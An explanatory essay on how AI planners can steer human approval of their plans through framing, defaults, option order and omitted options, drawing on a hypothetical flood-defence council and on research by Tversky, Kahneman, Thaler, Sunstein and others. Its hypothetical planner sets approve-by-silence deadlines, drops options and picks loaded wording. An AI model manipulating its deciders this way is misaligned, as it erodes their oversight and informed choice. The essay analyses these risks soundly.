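# Framing and choice architecture when AI planners present options for human approval

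## What happens when an AI system asks a person to approve a plan?

An AI planner is a computer program that takes a goal from a person and works out steps for reaching it. Most current planners run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write and to operate other software. Many planners show the person their plan and begin work only after the person approves it. The person can also reject the plan or ask for changes. Here, the planner is the AI system that prepares and describes the plan or options, and the decider is the person or body that approves, rejects or chooses.

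In this arrangement, people set the goal and the machine finds the means. Many programmers already work like this. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes a "Plan Mode" as a standard feature of AI coding tools. The programmer and the agent (an AI system that acts on its own through software tools) settle a plan before the agent changes anything. This lets the programmer control the approach and see the changes in advance.

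The person approves a written description of a plan. The planner wrote that description and could have written others that were just as accurate, and it had already selected which plans to present.

### From goal to signature

In a hypothetical coastal town of 10,000 households, the council asks an AI planner for flood defences. The planner proposes a barrier across the harbour mouth, which would protect 9,000 households and do nothing for the other 1,000. The town could also raise its sea wall, pay owners to make their houses watertight, or move the most exposed households inland. The council must consent before any work begins, so formally it has all the authority. But between the council's request and its approval, the planner makes a series of choices that the council may never notice.

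The goal a person gives a planner may be ambiguous. When a council asks for a plan to "defend the town", it could mean keeping water out of as many houses as possible, limiting the cost of the damage, or making sure that nobody drowns. The planner can ask which, or it can guess. Kumar and colleagues built a planning tool for spreadsheets that does both. They instructed the agent to read the workbook, ask questions where a request was ambiguous, and then write a plan in steps. The agent must not repeat a question that the user has ignored. If it needs the answer, it makes an assumption and states it in the plan. Their illustrative user, Khushi, asks for a household budget, skips a question about charts, and gets a plan with a category for debt payments that she doesn't need. She deletes the category, decides that she wants a chart after all, has the agent carry out the first four steps, checks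 the result and lets it finish. Approval works well here because she could see the unwanted category in the plan. Similarly, if the council ignores a question about whether it would consider moving people, the planner assumes an answer, and the council can easily correct that assumption only if the planner has written it down.

Then the planner investigates, choosing which storms to simulate, which prices to look up and how far to pursue each idea. An option with drawings and a budget will look more solid than an option with one line of text. The council cannot easily tell whether relocation is a vague idea or one the planner spent little time on.

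An AI planner also drops options, as it must, since a list of forty would be too long to be useful. But a council given a plain shortlist of three flood defences cannot tell from it that there were once four. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI coding tools. Developers cede decisions to agents, often without realising that the agents are settling important matters of design. The paper proposes a tool, tried by 14 programmers, that draws out these decisions by asking questions and keeps them in a list the programmer can edit.

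The planner then has to name, describe and order the surviving options. Kumar and colleagues limit a plan to seven steps of one sentence each and leave out low-level detail, so that users can read and edit it quickly. This is sensible, but it makes the wording of each sentence matter a good deal. With one short line for the barrier, the planner may write that it protects 9,000 households or that it leaves 1,000 exposed. It may call relocation "moving to safer ground" or "abandoning the harbour quarter". It also has to list one of the options first.

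Before asking for approval, the planner or its makers must decide which answers the person can give. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) shows its user one plan and offers two responses, revise or approve. A user who would prefer a different approach has to think of it unaided and request it as a revision. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers three answers, which its documentation page *Permission modes* lists in order. The first approves the plan and switches on "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The second approves the plan but has the user approve each edit, and the third keeps the agent planning. The prompt combines two questions, whether the plan is good and how closely the user wants to supervise the work, and it puts the approval with less supervision first. That order may only reflect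 what most users want.

A request for approval also needs a default for when nobody responds. In Claude Code's optional plan mode, the agent normally leaves the source files alone until the user approves the plan, so silence counts as a no. The flood planner could instead treat silence as approval by telling the council that work on the barrier will begin unless the council objects by Friday.

### Frame, default and menu

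A frame is one of several descriptions of an option that report the same outcomes. In a town of 10,000 households, "protects 9,000 households" and "leaves 1,000 households exposed" are two frames for the same barrier, because subtracting either number from the total gives the other. A councillor who does not know the total would learn something different from each description.

Description invariance is the requirement that a choice should not change when only the description of the options changes. A council that satisfies it approves the barrier under both sentences or under neither. The requirement comes from the theory of rational choice, and the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it central to their work on framing. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which made framing famous with a problem about an epidemic, they argued that people often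 violate it. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), they ranked the assumptions of the standard theory by how hard each is to give up. Many theorists had already abandoned the rule that a choice should ignore any circumstance in which all the options end alike, and transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) was open to question. They ranked invariance among the hardest to give up, as a principle so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

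Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) applies the invariance requirement to versions of a problem that people recognise as equivalent when they see them together. The 1986 paper applies it to descriptions that the decision maker would, on reflection, regard as describing the same problem, even if no such reflection takes place. Under either wording, the decision maker judges whether the descriptions are equivalent. If the council sees the two sentences about the barrier side by side and still insists that they differ in a way that matters to it, the planner cannot settle the question by showing that the figures are arithmetically equivalent.

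The default is the option that takes effect if the decider does nothing. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) observe in *Choice Architecture* that every decision must have a default, whether or not anyone has thought about it. Usually doing nothing leaves things as they are. Their counterexample is the dead man's switch on a chainsaw or lawnmower, which stops the blade when the operator lets go. A barrier with a Friday deadline is like a mower without the switch, because it keeps going unless somebody acts to stop it. They make an exception for what they call required choice, where the chooser cannot proceed without picking something. A council that had to vote for one named option before closing its meeting would face a required choice.

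The menu is the set of options that the planner puts before the decider. If the planner leaves relocation off the list, it changes the menu. Description invariance doesn't apply to this change, because the lists with and without relocation give the council different outcomes to choose from.

Choice architecture is how someone lays out options, through their wording, order, default, number and grouping. Thaler and colleagues call the person who organises the context of a decision a choice architect. They count doctors who describe treatments and officials who design ballots among them, though most of these people do not think of themselves that way. In their restaurant example, the chef decides which dishes to serve and someone else decides how to list them. An AI planner commonly does both jobs. In *Beyond nudges*, Johnson, Shu and colleagues (2012) similarly divide the field's tools into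 those that structure the task (what to present) and those that describe the options (how to present them). Menus and defaults belong to the first group and frames to the second. A planner's lean, its tendency to favour one defensible option over another, can show in any of these tools. In the flood case, the planner could lean towards the barrier through the verb in the barrier's description, the Friday deadline or the missing fourth option, and a council alert to loaded words might still miss the deadline.

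### Lies, news and recommendations

Framing differs from lying because the frames discussed here influence the decider with true statements. If the planner wrote that the barrier protects all 10,000 households, the council's engineer could catch the false claim, but a fact check would find no error in "protects 9,000 households".

Suppose the planner adds new information, such as that the 1,000 exposed households all stand in one low-lying district, or that the barrier will need costly repairs after twenty years. The council may well change its vote, and it would be right to, because it has learned something about the outcomes. The 1986 paper rules out only changes of mind caused by differences in presentation that leave the actual outcomes the same. In practice, one sentence can both change the frame and add information. "Leaves the 1,000 poorest households exposed" switches the frame and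 also reports who bears the risk, so a council that turned against the barrier after reading it might be responding to either.

A planner can also recommend an option openly, by writing that it favours the barrier and explaining why. The council then knows that it is reading advice, can ask about the reasoning, and can discount the advice if the planner's record is poor. A default is often a less open form of advice. Thaler and colleagues note that people are more likely to stay with a default when it is presented, explicitly or implicitly, as the normal or recommended course. Some councillors may let the Friday deadline pass because they are busy, and others because they think it means the experts have already decided.

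Leaving relocation off the list of options does not fit neatly under any of these headings. The planner has not redescribed or recommended anything, and whether it has lied depends on how it introduces the list. "The available options are as follows" would be false. A hurried reader could easily conclude from "Here are three options" that there are no others, even though that sentence is true.

A planner can frame a choice without a motive, because even a planner built only to be brief has to choose how to describe the barrier.

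### How common is approval already?

The flood case is invented, but its division of labour is common. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to either the user or Claude, the model behind the tool. The study separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and in what language, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

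The study counts decisions rather than formal approvals, but it shows how much work reaches a user at each reply. A typical session has about four turns. Each prompt sets off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred, and Claude writes about 2,400 words per turn. Claude took about eight actions a turn where users kept over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. The users who had handed over most of the planning therefore also checked in least often relative to the work done.

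The 70% figure supports, with some reservations, the view that people choose the ends. Anthropic compared its classifiers with automatic session records and with a stronger reference model, which agreed with them on most sessions, but it concedes that such classifiers remain hard to validate at scale. The analysis also leaves out non-interactive use, a substantial share of the total, where a person presumably decides less along the way. Finally, it is unclear who made the planning decision when Claude proposes two approaches and the user picks one. Crediting the user is reasonable, but so would be splitting the credit.

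A smaller study, *Atria Dawn* (2026), distinguishes who proposed a method from who selected it. A team built a large language model with the help of AI agents, then examined its own project using 769 task records from 56 participants and the agents' logs. Agents frequently proposed the methods, while humans kept most of the final decisions. This is one project, reported by its own developers, but the pattern matches the council's situation, in which people make the final decision and AI supplies many of the options.

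*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action, which many seem to approve by reflex. Approving a plan is therefore more than a formality, at least among programmers, who can often judge a plan for their own code better than a councillor can judge a plan for a harbour barrier. The 39% figure doesn't show how many of the accepted plans users would have rejected if the plans had been described differently.

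A feeling of control isn't much of a guide either, because people can value a planning stage that does little to change the result. In the spreadsheet study, 24 people used both the planning tool and an ordinary agent. They preferred the planning tool and rated it higher for collaboration, yet Kumar and colleagues found no notable differences in the resulting workbooks. With so few participants, they could have missed a modest difference.

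A better measure is the presentation effect, the difference in percentage points between how often deciders choose an option under two presentations. If 70 of 100 councils approve the barrier after reading that it protects 9,000 households, and 50 of 100 similar councils approve it after reading that it leaves 1,000 exposed, the effect is 20 points. The wording would have decided the outcome for at least a fifth of the councils, and for more if some moved in the opposite direction and cancelled out others. A small effect would not prove that the remaining councils had judged for themselves. Some might approve under either wording simply because the planner proposed the barrier. This is deferral, which means adopting the planner's option without reaching it by one's own judgment. Comparing wordings also cannot show what the councils would have done if relocation had been listed as an option.

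## How much do wording, defaults and order change human choices?

Psychologists measured how presentation affects choices long before AI planners existed. In their best-known result, the epidemic problem, framing shifted choices by 50 percentage points. Later studies have found an effect roughly half as large. Defaults can move choices by as much, while list order and most other small changes in presentation usually have much less effect.

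### The disease problem

In a 1981 study, Tversky and Kahneman gave questionnaires in class to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. One group of 152 read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that threatened to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. The questionnaire described the sure programme as "200 people will be saved". The risky one offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

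A separate group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under the sure programme, "400 people will die". The risky one carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so each programme had the same outcomes in both versions.

In the group that read about lives saved, 72% chose the sure programme, compared with 22% in the group that read about deaths. Both programmes save 200 people on average, and a reasonable person could prefer either the certainty or the gamble. But description invariance requires the same preference under both wordings, and given the 50-point gap, the wording must have determined the choice for at least half of these students.

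Classroom studies of this size often overstate an effect, so the replications matter more than the original. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), included the problem in a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples, 25 of them American and 11 from other countries. About 6,300 people answered it. The original study had a Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in units of the typical spread within them, of 1.13, and the replications had a combined d of 0.60. The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples, and no sample showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The effect varied between sites no more than chance would produce, and it made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory.

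Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, reports an earlier analysis in which he and his colleagues pooled more than 40 studies that closely followed the disease problem. On average, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a difference of 22 points. He also reports the results of *Accelerating psychological science with metastudies*, in which DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues tested many small variants of the problem. They changed what was at risk (human lives, animals, crops or money), the size of the stakes, the probabilities, the order of the options and the layout. The effect persisted across almost all of these changes and averaged about 26 points.

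### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explained the shift with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose under risk. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, a neutral outcome that they count as zero. Each further step away from that point, in either direction, matters less than the one before, so the difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120. A loss also hurts more than an equal gain pleases, a pattern called loss aversion. People also give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or high ones too little.

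In the disease problem, the word "saved" invites the reader to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains. The word "die" invites the reader to start from no deaths and count the dead as losses. Kühberger quotes the numbers from a 1992 revision of the theory, in which a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x costs 2.25 × x^0.88. Leaving probabilities at face value, the arithmetic runs as follows:

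- **Lives saved:** saving 200 for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93. The sure programme wins.
- **Deaths:** losing 400 for certain costs 2.25 × 400^0.88, or about 439. A two-thirds chance of losing 600 costs two-thirds of 2.25 × 600^0.88, or about 418. The gamble is now the lesser evil.

The factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the second case, so it cancels out. The preference reverses because the curve flattens. Loss aversion plays no part, although popular accounts often attribute the reversal to it.

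Prospect theory fits the average shift well, but its 1992 version also implies that the pattern should flip when probabilities are low, and Kühberger and his colleagues found no such flip in the pooled studies. The test itself also has a problem, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers both of its outcomes. When James Druckman (2001) stated that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die, the framing effect disappeared. Prospect theory could explain this if giving both numbers leaves the reader with no single reference point, but the finding fits a simpler account equally well, in which purely good descriptions attract people and purely bad ones put them off. Kühberger thinks that several processes are at work and that no single theory is likely to succeed.

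Two other experiments in the 1981 paper show that wording can change choices without any switch between gains and losses. In one, 85 people considered a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. The second stage offered a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. People had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. Another 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same overall odds as in the two-stage game, but only 42% chose the $30. The $30 in the two-stage game feels certain although it isn't. A flood planner could give the same impression by writing that the barrier will certainly hold if the storm comes from the south, and giving the chance of other storms in a different part of the plan.

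In the other experiment, which tested grouping, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% chose the opposite pair. But the opposite pair is better, because it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, while the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. When 86 other people saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. A planner that asks for approval one item at a time could therefore lead a careful person to approve a combination they would have rejected as a whole.

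### From lung cancer to ground beef

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) studied a more realistic decision. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery gave a better chance of surviving five years (34% against 22%) but carried a 10% risk of death during or soon after the operation. Radiation carried no such immediate risk.

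Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper reports that 18% of 247 people preferred radiation over surgery when they read survival figures ("90 live through the post-operative period"), compared with 44% of 336 people who read mortality figures ("10 die"). The 26-point difference was no smaller among experienced physicians. They attribute this to cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero looking like a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%.

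McNeil and colleagues also found that more participants chose surgery when the treatments were named rather than left unidentified, and when outcomes were given as life expectancy rather than cumulative probabilities. These changes do more than reframe the same information, because the word "surgery" brings to mind what readers already know or fear about operations. But a planner makes both choices whenever it labels an option and picks a statistic to summarise it.

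Researchers usually sort framing into three types. Risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, involves a choice between a sure option and a gamble. Attribute framing changes the description of a single feature, as when beef is labeled 80% lean or 20% fat. Goal framing encourages people to act by stressing either the benefits of acting or the costs of not acting.

The flood planner's two sentences about the barrier, 9,000 households protected or 1,000 exposed, are an example of attribute framing. Studies do find an effect from this kind of framing, but the evidence is thinner and the result depends on what researchers measure. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies) that covered 25 studies of food labels and found an average d of 0.47 in favour of the positive label. The effect on attitudes was large, at 0.82, but the effect on what people intended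 to do was close to zero, at 0.05. If the same held for councils, the word "protects" might make councillors think better of the barrier without changing most of their votes. Kühberger also cites evidence that the effect shrinks or vanishes once people have tasted the food, but this is harder to apply to a barrier, which nobody can try first.

Goal framing has the weakest effect of the three. *The Advantages of Compliance or the Disadvantages of Noncompliance?* (2006) pooled 165 effects from 50,780 people and found no general advantage for messages that stress losses. Kühberger, reviewing later analyses, reports very small and mostly insignificant effects. But in a field experiment on conference registration by Gächter and colleagues (2009), 93% of PhD students signed up early when the organisers described the price difference as a penalty for lateness, against 67% when they described it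 as a discount for being early. One experiment does not outweigh 165 pooled effects, but it shows that goal framing can have a large effect in a particular case even when the average is near zero.

The wording of a question can matter, as can the wording of the options. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said their country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 35 of their 36 samples, though its size varied a lot from place to place. An agent that asks "Should I allow this?" may therefore get a different answer from one that asks "Should I block this?"

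### Defaults

Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where they were not donors unless they signed up, and 42% agreed to donate. Another imagined a state where they were donors unless they declined, and 82% stayed in, a difference of 40 points. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% said yes. Since this rate was close to that of the group that started as donors, it seems that most people were willing to donate and that the opt-in rule held many of them back.

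The same paper compared consent to organ donation across European countries. In four countries where people had to opt in, between 4% and 28% had consented. In seven where they had to opt out, the lowest consent rate was 86% and most were above 98%. These figures made organ donation the standard example of the effect of defaults.

Opt-out rules raise actual donation far less than they raise registered consent. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised donation from about 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, an increase of about 16%. Arshad, Anderson and Sharif (2019) compared 35 wealthy countries and found 20.3 deceased donors per million in opt-out countries against 15.4 in opt-in countries, a gap that could be due to chance. Opt-out countries also had fewer living donors, and the total number of transplants was about the same. In many opt-out countries doctors still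 ask the family, and under either rule hospitals need staff and equipment to carry out transplants. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence, since the countries also differ in many other ways.

The gap between registration and transplants shows that a default has less effect on the outcome when someone can still intervene after it applies, as a donor's family can. If a planner starts building the barrier as soon as the council's deadline passes, nobody has that chance, so the registration figures are a better guide than the transplant figures to how much the default affects the outcome.

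*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults with about 74,000 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68, slightly larger than the framing effect in the replicated disease problem. Results varied widely, and in a few studies the default did nothing or backfired. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones. They also worked better when people took them as a recommendation, or felt they already had the default option and would be giving it up by switching.

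An AI planner's default is very likely to look like a recommendation, because the person deciding asked the planner for its expertise. The effects of planners' defaults are therefore probably at the stronger end of the range, though these studies did not test this.

### Order

Elections provide unusually good evidence about order because some places randomise or rotate the names on the ballot. Voters in different districts see the same candidates in different positions, so any systematic difference in votes between positions must come from the order.

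Koppell and Steen (2004) studied the 1998 Democratic primary in New York City, where the order of names on the ballot rotated from precinct to precinct. In 71 of 79 contests, candidates did better when they were listed first than in any other position. In seven of those contests, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin of victory. Ho and Imai (2008) used California's ballot-order lottery to study elections from 1978 to 2002. Being listed first made no significant difference to major-party candidates in general elections, but they gained one to three percentage points from it in primaries. In nonpartisan races, candidates gained about three points.

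Ballot order may influence voters more when they know little about the candidates. Voters in a general election can go by the party label, but those in a primary or school board election may know nothing about any of the candidates and choose the first acceptable one. Meredith and Salant (2013) found that candidates listed first in California's city council and school board elections won office four to five percentage points more often than they would have without order effects.

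These effects are small compared with those of defaults, but a few percentage points can decide a close vote, and a council looking at three unfamiliar engineering schemes is much like a voter looking at unfamiliar names. The ballot evidence probably transfers less well to a ranked shortlist, because a decision-maker may well assume that a planner lists its best option first, while voters have no reason to assume this of a randomised ballot.

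### What happens to the averages

Research on wording, defaults and order is subject to publication bias. Journals prefer positive results, so experiments that find no effect often go unpublished, and the average effect across published studies is too high. Statisticians can estimate and correct for the missing studies, with varying success.

The effect of framing on risky choices holds up well after correction for publication bias. Kühberger's 1998 analysis of more than 200 effects found an average d of 0.31 without correction, and his 2018 update with Steiger found a corrected average of 0.52. A correction would not normally raise an estimate, but the update also added twenty years of studies. Kühberger takes the result to mean that the field has no publication bias. He is summarising his own work, but the project by Klein and colleagues supports him independently, because it included every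 site's data regardless of the result. He also cites a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries that found an effect of almost the same size. Framing effects in moral judgment are less certain. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found a d of 0.50 when separate groups saw different wordings, but also found signs of publication bias.

The wider evidence on choice architecture has held up much less well. Researchers often use the term "nudges" for changes in presentation that aim to steer people without forbidding anything or changing the price. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined around 450 effects from more than 200 nudge studies and reported an average d of 0.43. Within months, Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a different correction for publication bias, and the average fell to 0.04. The title of their reply,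 *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, overstates their results. Effects varied a great deal between studies, so some nudges may work well, and they judged the evidence undecided for nudges that change the structure of a decision, including defaults.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing studies by getting the complete records of two large American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. Across 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. They attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge. The government trials mostly tested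 letters, emails and other messages, and very few changed a default. The 1.4 points is therefore a sensible estimate for the effect of a reworded reminder, but a poor one for the effect of a default, such as a plan where building begins after Friday unless someone objects.

Kühberger suggests converting standardised effects into percentages, which are easier to picture. The method converts the effect size d to a correlation, r = d/√(d² + 4). If choices are split roughly evenly overall, r × 100 is the difference between the two presentations in percentage points. A d of 0.60 gives an r of about 0.29, which corresponds to 36% choosing an option under one presentation and 64% under the other.

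| Change of presentation | Cohen's d | Approximate points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, original study | 1.13 | 49 (50 observed) | Klein and colleagues |
| Disease problem, 36 new samples | 0.60 | 29 | Klein and colleagues |
| Defaults | 0.68 | 32 | Jachimowicz and colleagues |
| Framing of moral judgments | 0.50 | 24 | McDonald and colleagues |
| Gain or loss wording in persuasive messages | 0.10 | 5 | Kühberger |
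| All nudges, before reanalysis | 0.43 | 21 | Mertens and colleagues |
| All nudges, after reanalysis | 0.04 | 2 | Maier and colleagues |

The conversion is most accurate when choices are split almost evenly. It comes within one percentage point of the original disease result, but it overstates the effect of presentation on options that very few people choose. A d of 0.60 roughly triples the odds of choosing an option. If 5% of deciders would pick relocation under one description, about 14% would pick it under a better one, a gain of 9 points rather than the 29 points given by the conversion.

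### Which effects are dependable?

Framing a choice between a sure thing and a gamble has the best-established effect of those considered here. It can be expected to shift choices by 20 to 30 points when the description mentions only the gain or only the loss from the sure option. Defaults probably have as strong an effect on average, but it is less predictable, and the evidence relies more on published studies that nobody has fully corrected. Order shifts choices by a few points among unfamiliar options and by little or nothing when people already have a reason to choose. Rewording a message to stress losses instead of gains usually has very little effect.

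Much of the variation in these effects comes from how firm the decider's preference already was. Ballot order has less effect when the ballot shows party labels, and the beef's label has less effect on people who taste the beef. An AI planner's presentation should therefore matter most where the decider knows least, which is also where people are most likely to want a planner's help. Stakes also matter. Kühberger and colleagues found the classic framing effect with larger payoffs, both real and hypothetical, but not with small ones, where people took the gamble. So a council may be affected by framing even when its decision is important.

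Predicting which people will be susceptible to these effects is much harder. Studies have tested preferences for intuitive or analytical thinking, personality, age and skill with numbers, but Kühberger found no trait that consistently makes much difference. People seem to show larger effects when hurried and smaller ones when made to deliberate, so the time someone spends on a plan may predict their susceptibility better than their traits do.

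## Can options be presented neutrally?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubt that anyone can present options neutrally. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), they argued that people's preferences are often ill-formed, and that defaults, frames and starting points will then inevitably influence what they choose. Their standard example is a cafeteria director who discovers that people's choices depend on how she arranges the food. She has to arrange it somehow, so she will influence her customers whatever she does. If they are right, a planner may likewise influence a council's choice of flood defences however it lays out the options.

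Applied to a planner, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every presentation needs some wording, some order and some outcome that follows if the decider does nothing.
2. Each of these affects what deciders choose.
3. So whoever presents the options influences the choice.

### Does every presentation affect the choice?

The planner cannot avoid choosing a wording and an order. Even if it replaced its sentences with a table of figures, it would have to decide which figures to include and which row to put first. Required choice would still leave a default, because the councillors might fail to agree, and the town would then meet the next storm with its current defences. Sunstein's *Nudging and Choice Architecture* lists the weather among the things that nudge people, and in the flood case the outcome would depend on the weather if the council did nothing.

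Whether wording and order affect a choice is a question of fact, and sometimes they barely do, as in the government trials of letters and emails. The effect also depends on who is deciding. The philosopher Jamie Kelly notes in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice* that the cafeteria example assumes customers without clear preferences, and assumes without proof that the order of the food matters. Someone set on a cheeseburger will find it wherever it is placed. Similarly, a council that had studied sea defences for ten years might vote the same way after reading any accurate description, in which case all of those descriptions would be neutral for that council.

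This objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Councils consult planners because they haven't spent ten years studying sea defences themselves, and defaults and some frames can move choices by 20 percentage points or more. Still, a presenter's influence may be small. The framing effect disappeared when Druckman gave both the number saved and the number who would die in the disease problem, so some presentations influence people far less than others.

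It is harder to say what the choice would be with no influence at all. Of the 100 councils in the earlier example, 70 approve the barrier under the favourable wording and 50 under the other, but neither figure is the rate at which councils approve it "on their own". Thaler and Sunstein's options for the director include arranging the food so that children pick what they would have chosen on their own. But if the children's choices depend on the arrangement, there may be no foods they would have chosen on their own.

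### From influence to steering

Thaler and Sunstein recommend that presenters use their influence to make people better off while leaving every option open, an approach they call libertarian paternalism. Kelly accepts that influence is unavoidable but argues that presenters can still avoid paternalism. For example, a cafeteria director could arrange the food to sell whatever earns her the largest bribes. She would then be influencing her customers without trying to help them.

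Kelly argues that good intentions don't settle which presentation to choose either. In his example, the cafeteria director has to pick one dish for the front of the line. Sea bass would be better for her customers' health, but it comes from far away, and a local egg salad would be better for the environment. A decent person could choose either. She can learn from experiments how much difference the front position makes, but not which dish should go there. A flood planner that could predict the effect of each wording would face the same problem. It might choose the wording most likely to produce the safest town, the lowest taxes or the best deal for the 1,000 households outside the barrier, but having to choose some wording would not justify any of these aims.

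Kelly points out that in their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein dropped the claim that paternalism is inevitable and said only that nudges are. A critic in Cato Unbound, the online magazine of a libertarian think tank, objects to the wording of the original claim. The critic argues that people tend to accept a description of a situation passively, so readers told to "abandon the less interesting question of whether to be paternalistic or not" may do so.

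In a 2010 essay, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that shaping a choice must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they think that deliberately shaping a choice imposes one agent's will on another, even if people would have been swayed just as much without it. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes the essay at length. Hausman and Welch imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing hidden messages during television programmes. This might threaten liberty more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts, because those drivers keep control of their own reasoning.

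On this view, the planner does nothing wrong by listing the barrier first, since something has to come first, unless it does so because it has worked out that councils tend to approve whatever heads the list. But the council can't tell the motive from the page, which would be the same in both cases. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about neutrality in general, that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent. With a language model, it may not even be clear that there is an intent to discern. Hausman and Welch also offer a comparison that doesn't depend on motives, which is whether the shaping distorts people's judgment more than they would have distorted it anyway. To make that comparison, the council needs a baseline, such as a page produced by a fair procedure.

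### Neutral procedures

The candidate listed first on a ballot may gain from it, but an election office that draws the order by lot has not favoured anyone. This suggests that a way of choosing presentations can be neutral even if no single presentation is. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge a related view, neutrality of justification, which holds that the case for a political principle should not depend on one idea of the good life being better than others. They allow that this may be achievable for people who accept its underlying values, such as tolerance.

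Listing flood defences in random order gives each the same chance of being first, but the town votes only once, so any advantage from being first goes to one option by luck. The planner can do better by giving councillors different lists. With four options and 24 councillors, six could see each option first, and the advantages would cancel out as long as each option benefits equally from being first.

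In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would advocate arranging food at random when a cafeteria director could arrange it to help her customers. Their argument is sound when the presenter knows something useful. Suppose the planner has found that one barrier design will probably fail within ten years. A lottery gives each design an equal chance of being listed first, but it serves the town badly if it puts that design above a sound sea wall. Random order also doesn't change how the options are worded or add an option, such as relocation, that the list omits.

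The planner could also pick the wording at random. If it tossed a coin for each of the 100 councils in the example, about 60 would approve on average. Nobody would have steered the councils, but the coin would have determined whether about a fifth of them approved a harbour barrier.

**Required active choice** removes the advantage an option gets from being the default. In the organ donor experiment, almost as many people agreed to donate under it as under the opt-out rule. Hausman and Welch approve of mandated choice because it counteracts people's weaknesses without pushing them towards any option. Sunstein has more reservations in *Choosing Not to Choose*. Many people would prefer to leave decisions about health or retirement plans to an institution they trust, and forcing them to decide overrides that preference, which he calls "choice-requiring paternalism".

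A council might have good reasons to wait, such as a seabed survey due next year. A planner that demands a vote for one of four defences rules out waiting, but it can fix this by listing "decide next year" as a fifth option and stating the risk of a flood in the meantime. Wording and order can still influence an active choice. They may even matter more, because councillors who would otherwise have left things alone now have to pick something.

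**Showing both frames** means writing that the barrier protects 9,000 households and leaves 1,000 exposed, so the council can see the gain and the loss without subtracting. But one of them still comes first, and both are measured in households. The barrier might look better or worse if the planner used the number of people, the value of property or the cost per home protected instead, and showing both frames doesn't remove the effect of that choice.

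Describing every feature both ways also makes the presentation long, since four options with five features each come to 40 statements. Fisher and colleagues warn that an AI system can overload people when it tries to present every reasonable viewpoint. They also warn that giving opposing views equal space can make a weak one seem as credible as a strong one. A planner could mislead the council in this way if it gave a remote risk of the barrier failing as much space as the protection the barrier offers.

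### Better off, as judged by themselves

The planner could instead use **the frame that deciders would endorse on reflection**. This is close to the standard in *Nudge*, where steering should make people better off, "as judged by themselves". For example, a planner could not use a flattering description to persuade the council to approve a barrier that it would soon regret.

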